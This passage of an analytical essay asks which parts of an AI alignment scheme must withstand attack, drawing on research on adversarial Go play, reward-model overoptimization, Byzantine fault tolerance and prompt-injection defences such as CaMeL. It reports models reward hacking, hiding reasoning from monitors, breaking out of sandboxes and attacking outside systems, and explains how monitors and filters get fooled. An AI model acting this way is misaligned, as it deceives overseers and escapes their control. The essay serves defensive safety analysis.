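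### Honesty and schmonesty

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, written when he was about to join Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how much it matters if training gives an AI slightly strange values. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals could create a worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. But he thinks developers need an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, and shouldn't be trying to build one they could trust with the whole future.

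Carlsmith compares turning down such opportunities to recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph. Image classifiers can do this reliably enough to be useful, even though they don't represent cats as humans do. Using one to produce the most cat-like image possible is a harder test, because any oddity in how it represents cats then affects the result. A rule against lying works more like recognition, since an honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

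Carlsmith imagines one AI motivated by honesty and another motivated by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produces the same behaviour throughout training. If honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty may well do the same for the second. Honest people also disagree about some far-fetched cases, but that alone is no reason to expect one of them to lie in an unusual situation. Even if the second AI looked for the most schmonest action, that action might be odd without being an attempt to take over the world. He says he has seen arguments that long-term goals are fragile in this way, but nothing comparable for the motives that lead an AI to accept correction.

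This supports Turner's claim that imperfect values can be good enough, though for a more modest kind of value. It also partly answers Shah, because a small error in a rule about what not to do may be less dangerous than a small error in a goal.

But Carlsmith has serious reservations. Some AIs will have to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and lying or seizing power would often help. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take power that it doesn't count as lying. Developers could give the rule against lying more weight, but too much would make the AI too cautious to be useful. He is also very worried that an AI could behave well in tests in order to mislead its developers, which image classifiers don't do. And an AI that could destroy the world has to be far more reliable than one that sorts photographs. Because he thinks relying on AIs with strange motives is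 so dangerous, he would use AIs of intermediate ability to help find a safer way to build more powerful ones.

The first reservation seriously weakens the comparison with photographs. Classifiers do well on unfamiliar pictures, but they often fail on pictures altered to fool them. An AI with a long-term goal might likewise search for options that serve the goal but that its rule happens to miss. Suppose the company tells its model to keep costs down for the next ten years and never to write a harmful change. A model that doesn't want to cause harm has no reason to look for gaps in its own idea of "harmful", but one that treats the rule only as an obstacle to cutting costs will look for them. The rule then has to withstand the same kind of search as Turner's grader.

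## Which parts of an alignment scheme have to withstand attack

Turner's argument implies that a part has to withstand attack only if something is searching for its mistakes. That rule is less strict than Coral's, but it leaves out the consequences of a failure. A designer can tolerate failures that do little harm, or that people notice and fix, even in a part under heavy attack.

Four questions cover these cases:

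1. Would this part's failure alone allow a catastrophe?
2. Does anything search for its failures, and with what access?
3. Would people see a failure in time to act?
4. Could they then repair it?

A part of an alignment scheme is adversarially robust if it works correctly even on inputs chosen to make it fail. It needs this robustness if its failure alone would be catastrophic, something is looking for that failure, and people would either notice too late or be unable to undo it. If nothing is looking for the failure, the part needs to be reliable instead, like the detector Shah described. If people would notice the failure in time and could repair it, detecting it well may matter more than making the part robust.

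### The company's five parts

Suppose the company with the AI-written software has repaired its sandbox, so that a change goes live only if the monitor and the approver both pass it. Outsiders can send requests and plant text in files. Training may also have taught the model to try to get its changes accepted, whether or not they are safe.

| Part | Is its failure alone enough? | What searches for failures? | Would people see one in time? | Could they repair it? |
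|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | No, if the monitor or the approver stops the bad change | Outsiders, through requests and planted text | Usually, when a check stops the change | Yes, by retraining or withdrawing the model |
| Reward model | No, but it can spoil the trained model | The training algorithm, which gets a score for every attempt | Often not, since good work and a successful trick both score well | Yes, but the trained model keeps what it learned |
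| Monitor | No, if the approver stops the change | The trained model and outsiders, and also training if the monitor's verdicts affect scores | Only if someone else checks what it passed | Yes, but someone must recheck earlier changes |
| Human approver | No, if the monitor stops the change | The trained model and outsiders, and also training, because the reward model predicts what people like | Perhaps only after the harm | Slowly, with more time, training or a second reader |
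| Sandbox | Yes, if the trained model uses the gap | The trained model, from inside | Only if an attempt sets off an alarm outside the sandbox | The hole, yes, but perhaps not the harm done by what got out |

Only the sandbox clearly has to withstand attack by itself. Either the monitor or the approver can fail as long as the other still works, but the company has to treat them as a single part if the same change could fool both.

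In the sandbox's row, the alarm matters as much as the containment. After security incidents in its cyber evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, an outside commentary, argues that the alert is the important step because even a blocked attempt is a warning about the model. A sandbox that only blocked such attempts would let the model keep trying until it found one that worked.

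### Main systems and helpers

The second question resembles one that the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI asked about entire alignment methods in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). FAR.AI separates the main system, which acts in the world, from its helpers, the AI systems that developers use to train or check it. At the company, the trained model is the main system, and the reward model and an AI monitor are helpers.

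A main system is likely to exploit a helper if it has both the ability and an incentive to do so. Its ability depends on its computing power and its access to the helper. With black-box access, it has only rough information about how the helper works; with grey-box access, it can try inputs and see the results; with white-box access, it has the helper's code and internal numbers. The incentive is strongest when the helper's scores are used to train the main system, because finding the helper's mistakes is then one way to earn reward.

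FAR.AI rated five kinds of method:

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation with amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

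Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. It gets the same rating as an ordinary reward model because the main system still trains on the judge's verdict. It may protect people from one kind of trick, but not from a trick that fools both them and the AI assisting them.

In imitation learning, the main system copies human demonstrations, so it isn't rewarded for impressing a judge. The closest thing to cheating is copying the examples too closely, which is fairly harmless. But the system will end up only about as good as the people it copies. Amplification is meant to overcome that limit by letting a model trained this way question copies of itself. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail, but it also has detailed information about their weaknesses, and one bad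 answer could spread to every answer that depends on it.

An auditing tool inspects the main system without training it. FAR.AI still rates the system's incentive to exploit the tool as medium, partly because a company is unlikely to scrap an expensive model that fails one inspection. The company will probably adjust the training and try again, and each new version is another chance to get past the tool by luck.

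FAR.AI calls the ratings subjective and doesn't derive them from measured rates of exploitation. It also doesn't explain how it combined the first two columns into the third, though adding them with low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3 gives the same order. The order seems easier to defend than the levels, since it follows from whose verdict the main system trains on.

### Why a gullible helper may be worse than a gullible AI

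FAR.AI worries more about a vulnerable helper than about an aligned main system that can be tricked. An aligned system that is tricked makes a mistake, and a capable one may be able to find and correct its own weakness. But a main system that exploits its helper during training may become a capable system with the wrong goals, which it would keep pursuing after people stop paying attention to the helper.

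This ranking suits a threat model in which the worst outcome is a powerful misaligned AI, but it suits the company less well. An outsider who tricks an aligned model into writing a harmful change gets control of the servers, which is what the company wanted to prevent. FAR.AI's second concern is similar. It warns that an aligned but exploitable AI might be unable to hold back hostile people or other AI systems, and that a well-resourced government might trick it into acting against its owners.

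A helper's weakness isn't always dangerous, though. FAR.AI imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for arriving, takes away 10 for a crash and, because of a flaw, gives 3 for circling the block when certain stickers are on the road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time, but a crash would still score worst. People can find the reward model's mistakes, so it fails the second question, but it passes the first.

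FAR.AI counts robustness as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if people can still cheat them in a trade. It gave a 20% chance that this would happen before AI transforms the economy, 45% that it would happen afterwards and 35% that it never would. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, most alignment methods will have to work with AI helpers that can be fooled.

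### A Go champion with a blind spot

Helpers may not become robust simply by becoming more capable. The best-known evidence for this comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It played far better than any human, and because it had learned by playing against itself, it had always trained against an opponent.

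Researchers trained a second program only to beat the Go program KataGo, with grey-box access to a fixed copy of it. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was playing well above the level of the best humans. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, though human amateurs could beat the attacker.

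KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, and sometimes until the move before the loss. The company should therefore not expect a monitor's confidence to drop when someone is fooling it. Searching more positions helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

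Restricting access gave only partial protection. The attacker won 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong Go programs it had never played. But a human expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker lost all 50 games against one of the resulting versions. After about 50% more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against that version, using a slight variation on the same trick.

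*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The second alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it 81% of the time when the defender used a moderate amount of search. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, which also lost to ring attacks.

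These results concern one game, and the defences did make attacks harder. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo too hard to exploit. Still, the experiments are strong evidence against assuming that a part is robust because it performs very well on average or defeats every attack its designers have collected.

### How much pressure a reward model can take

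Unlike a Go program, which has an obvious attacker, a reward model usually faces only the training algorithm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of training against a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a true measure of quality to compare with the reward model's scores, but human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on those smaller models.

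They tried two methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's answers. If *R* is the gain in the gold score, the results fitted

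*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat up the gain. Each method has its own α and β. (The second formula probably fails very close to *d* = 0.)

For best-of-*n*, *R* peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. The divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing among about 150 answers gives the best result. Choosing among 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer, and choosing among more would be worse. For reinforcement learning, *R* peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

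Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, the model may have learned that longer answers are better from examples where that was true, and keep giving longer answers higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall. If the reward model's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the noise varied as much as the quality did, half of any apparent gain would be real, so the true score would keep rising, only more slowly.

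Larger reward models, and models trained on more comparisons, held up better. Fresh ratings should also help. If developers retrain the reward model *k* times, and each stage follows the same formula over a distance of *d*/*k*, the total gain increases by β*d* log *k*. The researchers calculated this increase but didn't test it.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

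Given the formulas, a simple precaution would be to stop training at the peak. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold model, but the company sees only its reward model's rising score unless it regularly pays people to judge samples independently. Gao and colleagues also warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may break down for models that can.

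### Models that know they are cheating

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. By 2025, models were exploiting their scorers this way with some understanding of what they were doing. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the independent evaluator's tests of OpenAI's model o3. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans respected the user's intention, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten.

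Telling the model not to cheat made little difference. On one task, it planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs, and the rate was still 80% when METR added a request not to cheat. The rate was 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended, but with so few runs, that increase may be due to chance.

Access to the scoring code seems to have mattered more. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set where it could read all of the scoring code. METR cautions that the second set was also harder and that o3 worked with different software there. The visible code may therefore not account for the whole gap, but hiding it takes a company little effort.

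*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, reports that later models have cheated in more elaborate ways. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. MIRI has a position in this debate, but the survey includes contrary results. More capable models cheated less overall on one benchmark. On others they cheated more, though particular companies' models were exceptions.

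The survey also describes a case in which OpenAI noticed a problem too late and its repair didn't last. For more than two months in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the models' access, fixed the holes and carried on training, but training had already rewarded the models for looking for holes. Within days they had found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test.

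Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether cheating in training could produce such behaviour. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, they trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments in which they knew a model could cheat. In simulated tests, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' computers to steal an answer key and tried to get round safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

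FAR.AI feared this kind of damage from a vulnerable helper system. Training with flawed scorers produced a main system that attacked the sandbox and the monitor, so the "no" in the first column of the reward model's row is less reassuring than it looks.

An earlier OpenAI experiment, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found less harm. A model trained to reward hack became more deceptive about its use of tools but scored 0% on the main test for misalignment. That score may reflect the test's limits more than the model's alignment. Qi and colleagues' model also appeared aligned wherever no grader was evident, and they found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research, so an ordinary alignment test could easily have passed it.

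### Hardening a part or taking the pressure off

A designer who finds that a part can't withstand the pressure on it can strengthen the part or reduce the pressure. Strengthening parts has a discouraging record. The computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini says in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that his field wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years on image classifiers that small changes to a picture can fool, but made very limited progress. He broke one defence, published at a leading security conference, by changing one character in the code that tested it, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

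Carlini can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to do this for a language model. The company could therefore harden its AI monitor and have no good way to tell whether it had worked. He advises alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without first solving this one.

FAR.AI gives a reason not to abandon hardening altogether. Code-breakers defeated one cipher after another for centuries, and the 1975 American encryption standard was broken in 1999, but its 2001 successor still appears secure. Defenders of AI systems might have a similar breakthrough, but a company that has to train a model this year can't plan on it.

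Reducing the pressure on a part requires some care. For example, penalizing detected cheating can put pressure on the monitor that detects it. Suppose an honest solution scores 1, an undetected cheat scores 2, and a cheat that the monitor flags scores −1. A kind of cheat that the monitor catches 90% of the time earns −0.7 on average, so training discourages it. A kind that it catches only 10% of the time earns 1.7 on average, so training reinforces it over honest work. The penalty has turned the monitor into another grader, and training now selects for cheats that the monitor misses.

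The company could instead discard flagged attempts from training. Caught cheats would then be neither rewarded nor punished, but missed ones would still earn 2. *Steering RL Training* compared the two policies and found that both stopped reward hacking without making the model worse at its tasks when the monitor had access to the truth about which attempts were cheats. Less accurate monitors, the only kind real developers have, still reduced reward hacking.

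METR suggests a third policy, using the monitor to find the hole in the scoring code and then fixing it. The cheat then no longer raises the model's score, whether or not the monitor would have caught it next time. This takes more work and fixes only the holes that somebody finds, but it doesn't train the model to avoid detection.

The same argument applies to the reasoning a model writes while it works through a problem, which can reveal a lot. METR built a classifier to look for cheating in this reasoning, and OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR read the highest-scoring reasoning and confirmed that it discussed cheating. A developer may want to penalise the model for such thoughts. OpenAI tried something like this in a 2025 experiment, which, according to Rogero, showed that building the monitor into the training signal can lead a model to disguise its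 reasoning while it goes on cheating.

That would leave the company with a model that still cheats and without its best means of detecting the cheating. To avoid this, OpenAI proposes hiding the model's reasoning from graders during training. The monitor can then remain fairly easy to fool, as long as nothing teaches the model to fool it.

Hiding the reasoning protects it from only one source of pressure. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training on answers alone may still change how the model reasons. Reasoning can also become hard to read even when the model isn't trying to deceive. METR found that o3's reasoning was terse and often not in complete sentences, though still clear enough to follow. It warned that developers might train later models to do more of their reasoning outside ordinary language.

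FAR.AI points out that even a tool used only for inspection comes under some pressure if developers use its results to decide whether to continue a training run or how to adjust it. Suppose nine out of ten training runs produce a model that cheats, and the monitor catches 90% of those models and never flags an honest one. If the company keeps retraining until a model passes, there is a 47% chance that the model it deploys cheats. The company would do better to treat the first failed inspection as evidence that something is wrong with its training.

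## Whether parts that can be broken can make up a sound system

A company that can neither harden its monitor nor reduce the pressure on it may hope that another part of the system will catch what the monitor misses. Coral's seven hidden keys suggest that this may not work, since anyone who could find one could probably find them all. But computer scientists have built systems that keep working while an enemy controls some of their parts, and they know exactly how many compromised parts such a system can tolerate.

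### Why outvoting one liar takes four computers

Byzantine fault tolerance keeps a service correct even if some of the computers running it behave arbitrarily, including by sending false messages. Each computer runs a copy of the service, and a user accepts an answer only when enough of the computers agree on it. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) described a version fast enough for everyday use. A file system replicated this way ran only 3% slower than a standard one.

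To tolerate *f* faulty replicas, the system needs *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 replicas, which means four for one fault and seven for two. A faulty replica may never reply, so the system has to be able to proceed after only *n* − *f* replies. The missing replies may be from honest replicas with slow connections, in which case *f* of the replies received could be false. The honest replies must still outnumber the false ones, so *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*. With four replicas, the system waits for three replies, at least two of which are honest, whereas with three replicas it might have to proceed with one honest reply and one false one.

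This derivation doesn't depend on why replicas fail, and Castro and Liskov even let the attacker coordinate the faulty ones. Independence matters for arguing that no more than *f* replicas will be faulty at once. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each of four replicas. If the break-ins are independent, he has about a 0.06% chance, or one in 1,700, of taking over two or more. If all four run the same software with the same hole, whoever breaks into one can break into all of them, and the chance is 1%. Castro and Liskov therefore suggest giving each replica different code and a different operating system, password and administrator.

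Replication doesn't protect secrets, because a single faulty replica can leak what it knows. With the same figures and independent break-ins, the chance of a leak rises from 1% with one computer to 3.9% with four. The method also needs correct replicas to give identical answers. Two good AI models will write different code for the same feature, so the company in the running example couldn't have four models write each change and take a vote on the code. It could, however, have the models vote on whether to release a change.

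### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Giving each replica different code helps only if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a test of this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program already tested on several million.

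Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but this happened on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults turned up in more than one program, and all the shared faults that the researchers had examined involved programs from both universities. For example, more than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

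Programs can share a fault and still rarely fail on the same test. Four students wrote programs that compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which causes errors when the computer rounds the numbers. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times.

We can use Knight and Leveson's counts to work out how much a majority vote among three programs would have helped. A program picked at random failed on about 702 tests in a million. With three picked at random, at least two failed together on about 37 tests in a million, so the vote was about 19 times as reliable as one program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been over 600 times as reliable. The vote was clearly worth having, but anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor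 of more than 30.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and didn't conclude that the method never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli argue more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million runs on average. A tester would need about 300 million runs without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse. At one run a second, that would take nine and a half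 years.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of one program, now that language models write code so cheaply. But if one model writes every version, or several models trained on much the same text do, I would expect the versions to share mistakes at least as much as the 27 students' programs did.

### Common failures and findable ones

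Suppose the company's monitor and its human approver each miss 10% of bad changes. If each misses a fraction *p*, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss the same change with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose a company checks changes with a monitor and then an approver, and each misses 10% of bad changes. If their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of bad changes get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%, which means the approver misses 55% of the bad changes that get past the monitor. The company could estimate the correlation by planting 1,000 changes it knows to be bad and counting how many get past both checks. It should expect about 10 if the checks are independent and 55 if the correlation is 0.5.

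An attacker makes this estimate much less useful, because it measures how common shared failures are, and he only needs to find one. If each independent try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million tries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/*e*,

or about 63%. At the company, an outsider would need about 100 tries to reach the same 63% with independent checks, and about 18 with correlated ones. An attacker who learns from each refusal would need fewer. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, applies the same reasoning to filters that detect 99% of new attacks: "in application security 99% is a failing grade".

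Repeated tries help an outsider much less if a failed try can get him shut out. Suppose the independent checks let through 1% of tries, and each failed try has a 50% chance of getting him shut out for good. He then has only about a 2% chance of ever succeeding, however many tries he planned, because the company will probably stop him after one or two. A third independent check that also misses 10% would reduce the chance per try to 0.1%, but without the shut-out he would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. For a company whose attackers can keep trying, noticing the first attempts may therefore help more than adding another check, but only if an attacker who is shut out can't come back under another name.

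### Whether alignment methods fail together

The same arithmetic applies to the methods developers use to make a model safe in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten independent methods, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail only once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance that all ten fail is 10%, which is worse than relying on one method that fails 1% of the time.

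Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods fit easily into how companies train models today: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to

- large or sudden jumps in AI capability
- models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour
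- narrow bad training that spreads into general bad behaviour
- tasks on which judging an answer isn't much easier than producing one
- training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The two methods that can use an AI as supervisor are also vulnerable to collusion between the AIs. A developer who combined all three would therefore gain less than one might expect from three methods.

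Some combinations are more promising in theory, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, and needs no judge. Dung and Mai say the main weakness the two methods share is that their training may carry over badly to new situations. They also know of no highly capable general system trained with debate.

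They also recommend that researchers often choose a method with unusual weaknesses over one with a lower failure rate. The formula supports this. Suppose a developer already has a method that fails 10% of the time. If a second method fails 5% of the time and its failures have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's, there is a 4.4% chance that both fail. If the second method instead fails 10% of the time but independently of the first, that chance is 1%.

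The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. They judged whether each condition could defeat each method, not how often two methods would fail on the same occasion. The students' cosine mistake shows how much those can differ. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other outside controls, so the analysis doesn't show whether the company's monitor and sandbox would fail together. I think it is good evidence against assuming that several training methods add up to strong protection, but weak evidence about which ones to combine.

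### Making a whole harder to fool than its parts

Voting among copies of one model can reduce its random errors, but it can't help with an input on which every copy fails. In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way around this called security amplification. He measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. The aim is to use many runs of a system to build a slower one that is several times harder to attack, train a fast model to imitate the slower one, and then repeat.

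Each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. If the difficulty doubles with each round, 20 rounds make an attack about a million times as hard. If each round only adds the original difficulty again, 20 rounds make it 21 times as hard.

Christiano's suggested method, meta-execution, divides the input among copies of a model so that no copy sees all of it. The copies share every weakness, but an attacker has less control over what each one reads. Christiano imagines a model that fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. One copy might see only a list of words, each of which another copy has read and can answer questions about. Other copies work out what the sentence means from those answers. Sending the phrase is no longer enough, because the attacker has to get the copies to put it together themselves, and they may vary their wording at random to make that difficult.

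The method works less well against bad arguments that people find convincing. Copies could check an argument step by step, and other copies could check their work. But Christiano worried that an argument might stay convincing at every level, in which case more rounds would not make it harder to use. He also noted that the starting system must already be fairly secure, and that the method removes weaknesses inherited from people but not those that training introduces.

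He later added that meta-execution can't work by itself, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Years afterwards, a reader who had found almost no recent discussion of the idea compared it to building a bureaucracy from well-behaved agents. The reader doubted that the bureaucracy would necessarily behave well, which seems a fair doubt. Security amplification is a clear account of what breakable parts would have to achieve, but nobody appears to have shown that a system can achieve this.

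### Limiting what a fooled model can cause

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, defends against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or a web page and an AI assistant that reads the text obeys them. It is designed on the assumption that a model can be fooled, and it restricts what happens next. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, said CaMeL seemed an important advance.

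Willison, whose earlier proposal CaMeL builds on, explains CaMeL with the example of a user who asks it to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. A quarantined model reads the notes and returns the details, but can't use tools. In Willison's original design, someone who tampered with the notes could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where every value came from. Because the address came from the notes, the interpreter sends the document only if the user's policies list that address as trusted, and otherwise asks the user.

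*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, says that designs of this kind offer guarantees that hold whether or not the model resists the injection. The text in the notes can't change which steps the program takes. This also means CaMeL can't do tasks in which the next step has to depend on untrusted text. The survey also describes RobustRAG, which is closer to Byzantine fault tolerance. It handles each retrieved passage separately and combines the answers, so that a limited number of corrupted passages provably can't change the result.

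CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests assistants on everyday tasks with and without injections. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, got a more mixed result when they reran CaMeL on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, three times each and with two models. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other when its policies were off, but 37.5% with each model when they were on.

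The policies stopped every injection in the 588 attack runs that finished, out of 864 planned. Without them, five injections got through in 622 runs. Splitting the work between two models had already stopped more than 99% of these attacks, and the policies stopped the rest but lost almost half the useful work. That trade may be worthwhile for a bank, since an attacker would concentrate on whatever gets through. However, the benchmark has a fixed set of nine attacks per task, so the case for CaMeL rests more on its design than on this score. The usefulness figures are also uncertain by about 27 percentage points either way, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with a system of their own.

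The system completed 65% to 75% of the tasks with its checks always on, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The planning model can state in advance which outside data the program may act on, which restores some of the usefulness lost to the checks. Both successful attacks came from one task, in which the user told the assistant to pay whatever bill was in a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Recording where data came from doesn't prevent this, because a real bill and a false one in the same file have the same recorded source.

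That limit would matter a lot to the company with the AI-written software. Its model writes code in response to outsiders' requests, so by CaMeL's rules almost all of the code comes from an untrusted source. A policy could stop the model from sending passwords to a stranger or editing the list of approvers, but it couldn't distinguish safe code from dangerous code.

### The model as a suspect

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) applies Anderson's reference monitor to AI more directly. In its design, the model may only propose an action from a fixed list. A small conventional program, the checker, compares the proposal with the user's permissions, and a second one carries out the action if the checker allows it. Bhattarai and Vu prove that nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action if the checker is correct and nothing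 can bypass it.

With that proviso, the theorem follows almost by definition, but designers can still use it to work out where to look for flaws. Bhattarai and Vu also argue that training alone can never give such a guarantee, because a model receives its instructions and any outside text as one stream, and whatever marks a passage as an instruction is itself text that an attacker could imitate. A designer therefore can't promise that a model won't be fooled, although not every model necessarily will be.

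They claim only that the model can't do what the user isn't permitted to do. Someone with permission to send emails can still send harmful ones. The claim also doesn't cover a trained model with harmful goals, and CaMeL doesn't seem to cover that threat either, since its privileged model writes the plan. Both designs would limit such a model to actions the rules allow, but at the company those include proposing code.

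Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* quotes a stricter rule: once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger any action with consequences. The company could follow this rule by treating everything the model writes as a proposal. It would then rely again on the monitor and the approver, and also on the sandbox that enforces their decisions.

### The part that keeps the others apart

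Every design that works has some part that must not break. Castro and Liskov's system doesn't depend on any single replica, but it does depend on its digital signatures, because an attacker who could forge them could pose as the honest replicas. A vote among several programs depends on a voter that counts correctly. CaMeL depends on its interpreter, which is part of its trusted computing base.

Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter missed some of the ways secret information can influence later values, and that part of the surrounding software didn't track such influence at all. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes some of the difficulty to Python, the language CaMeL's plans are written in, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. A fault in this tracking matters more than a fooled model, because CaMeL is designed on the assumption that models will be fooled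 and has no other safeguard if the interpreter fails.

Security now depends on the interpreter that enforces the separation, but this is still progress, because people can check an interpreter in ways that they can't check a neural network. Garby and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They proved that protected data can't influence the results an outsider sees, apart from exceptions that the program states openly and whatever can be learned from whether it finishes. The proof doesn't cover the policies, which people have to write and keep up to date. CaMeL's developers also worry that users who have to approve too many actions will start approving all of them. If a user's approval is the only safeguard against sending a document to the wrong address, security also depends on that user checking each request carefully.

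Breakable parts can therefore make up a sound system under four conditions:

1. The design states how many of them can fail at once.
2. There is a reason to think that an attacker can't break more than that, beyond the parts' good average performance.
3. He can't keep trying until he succeeds.
4. Whatever combines the parts or keeps them apart withstands attack.

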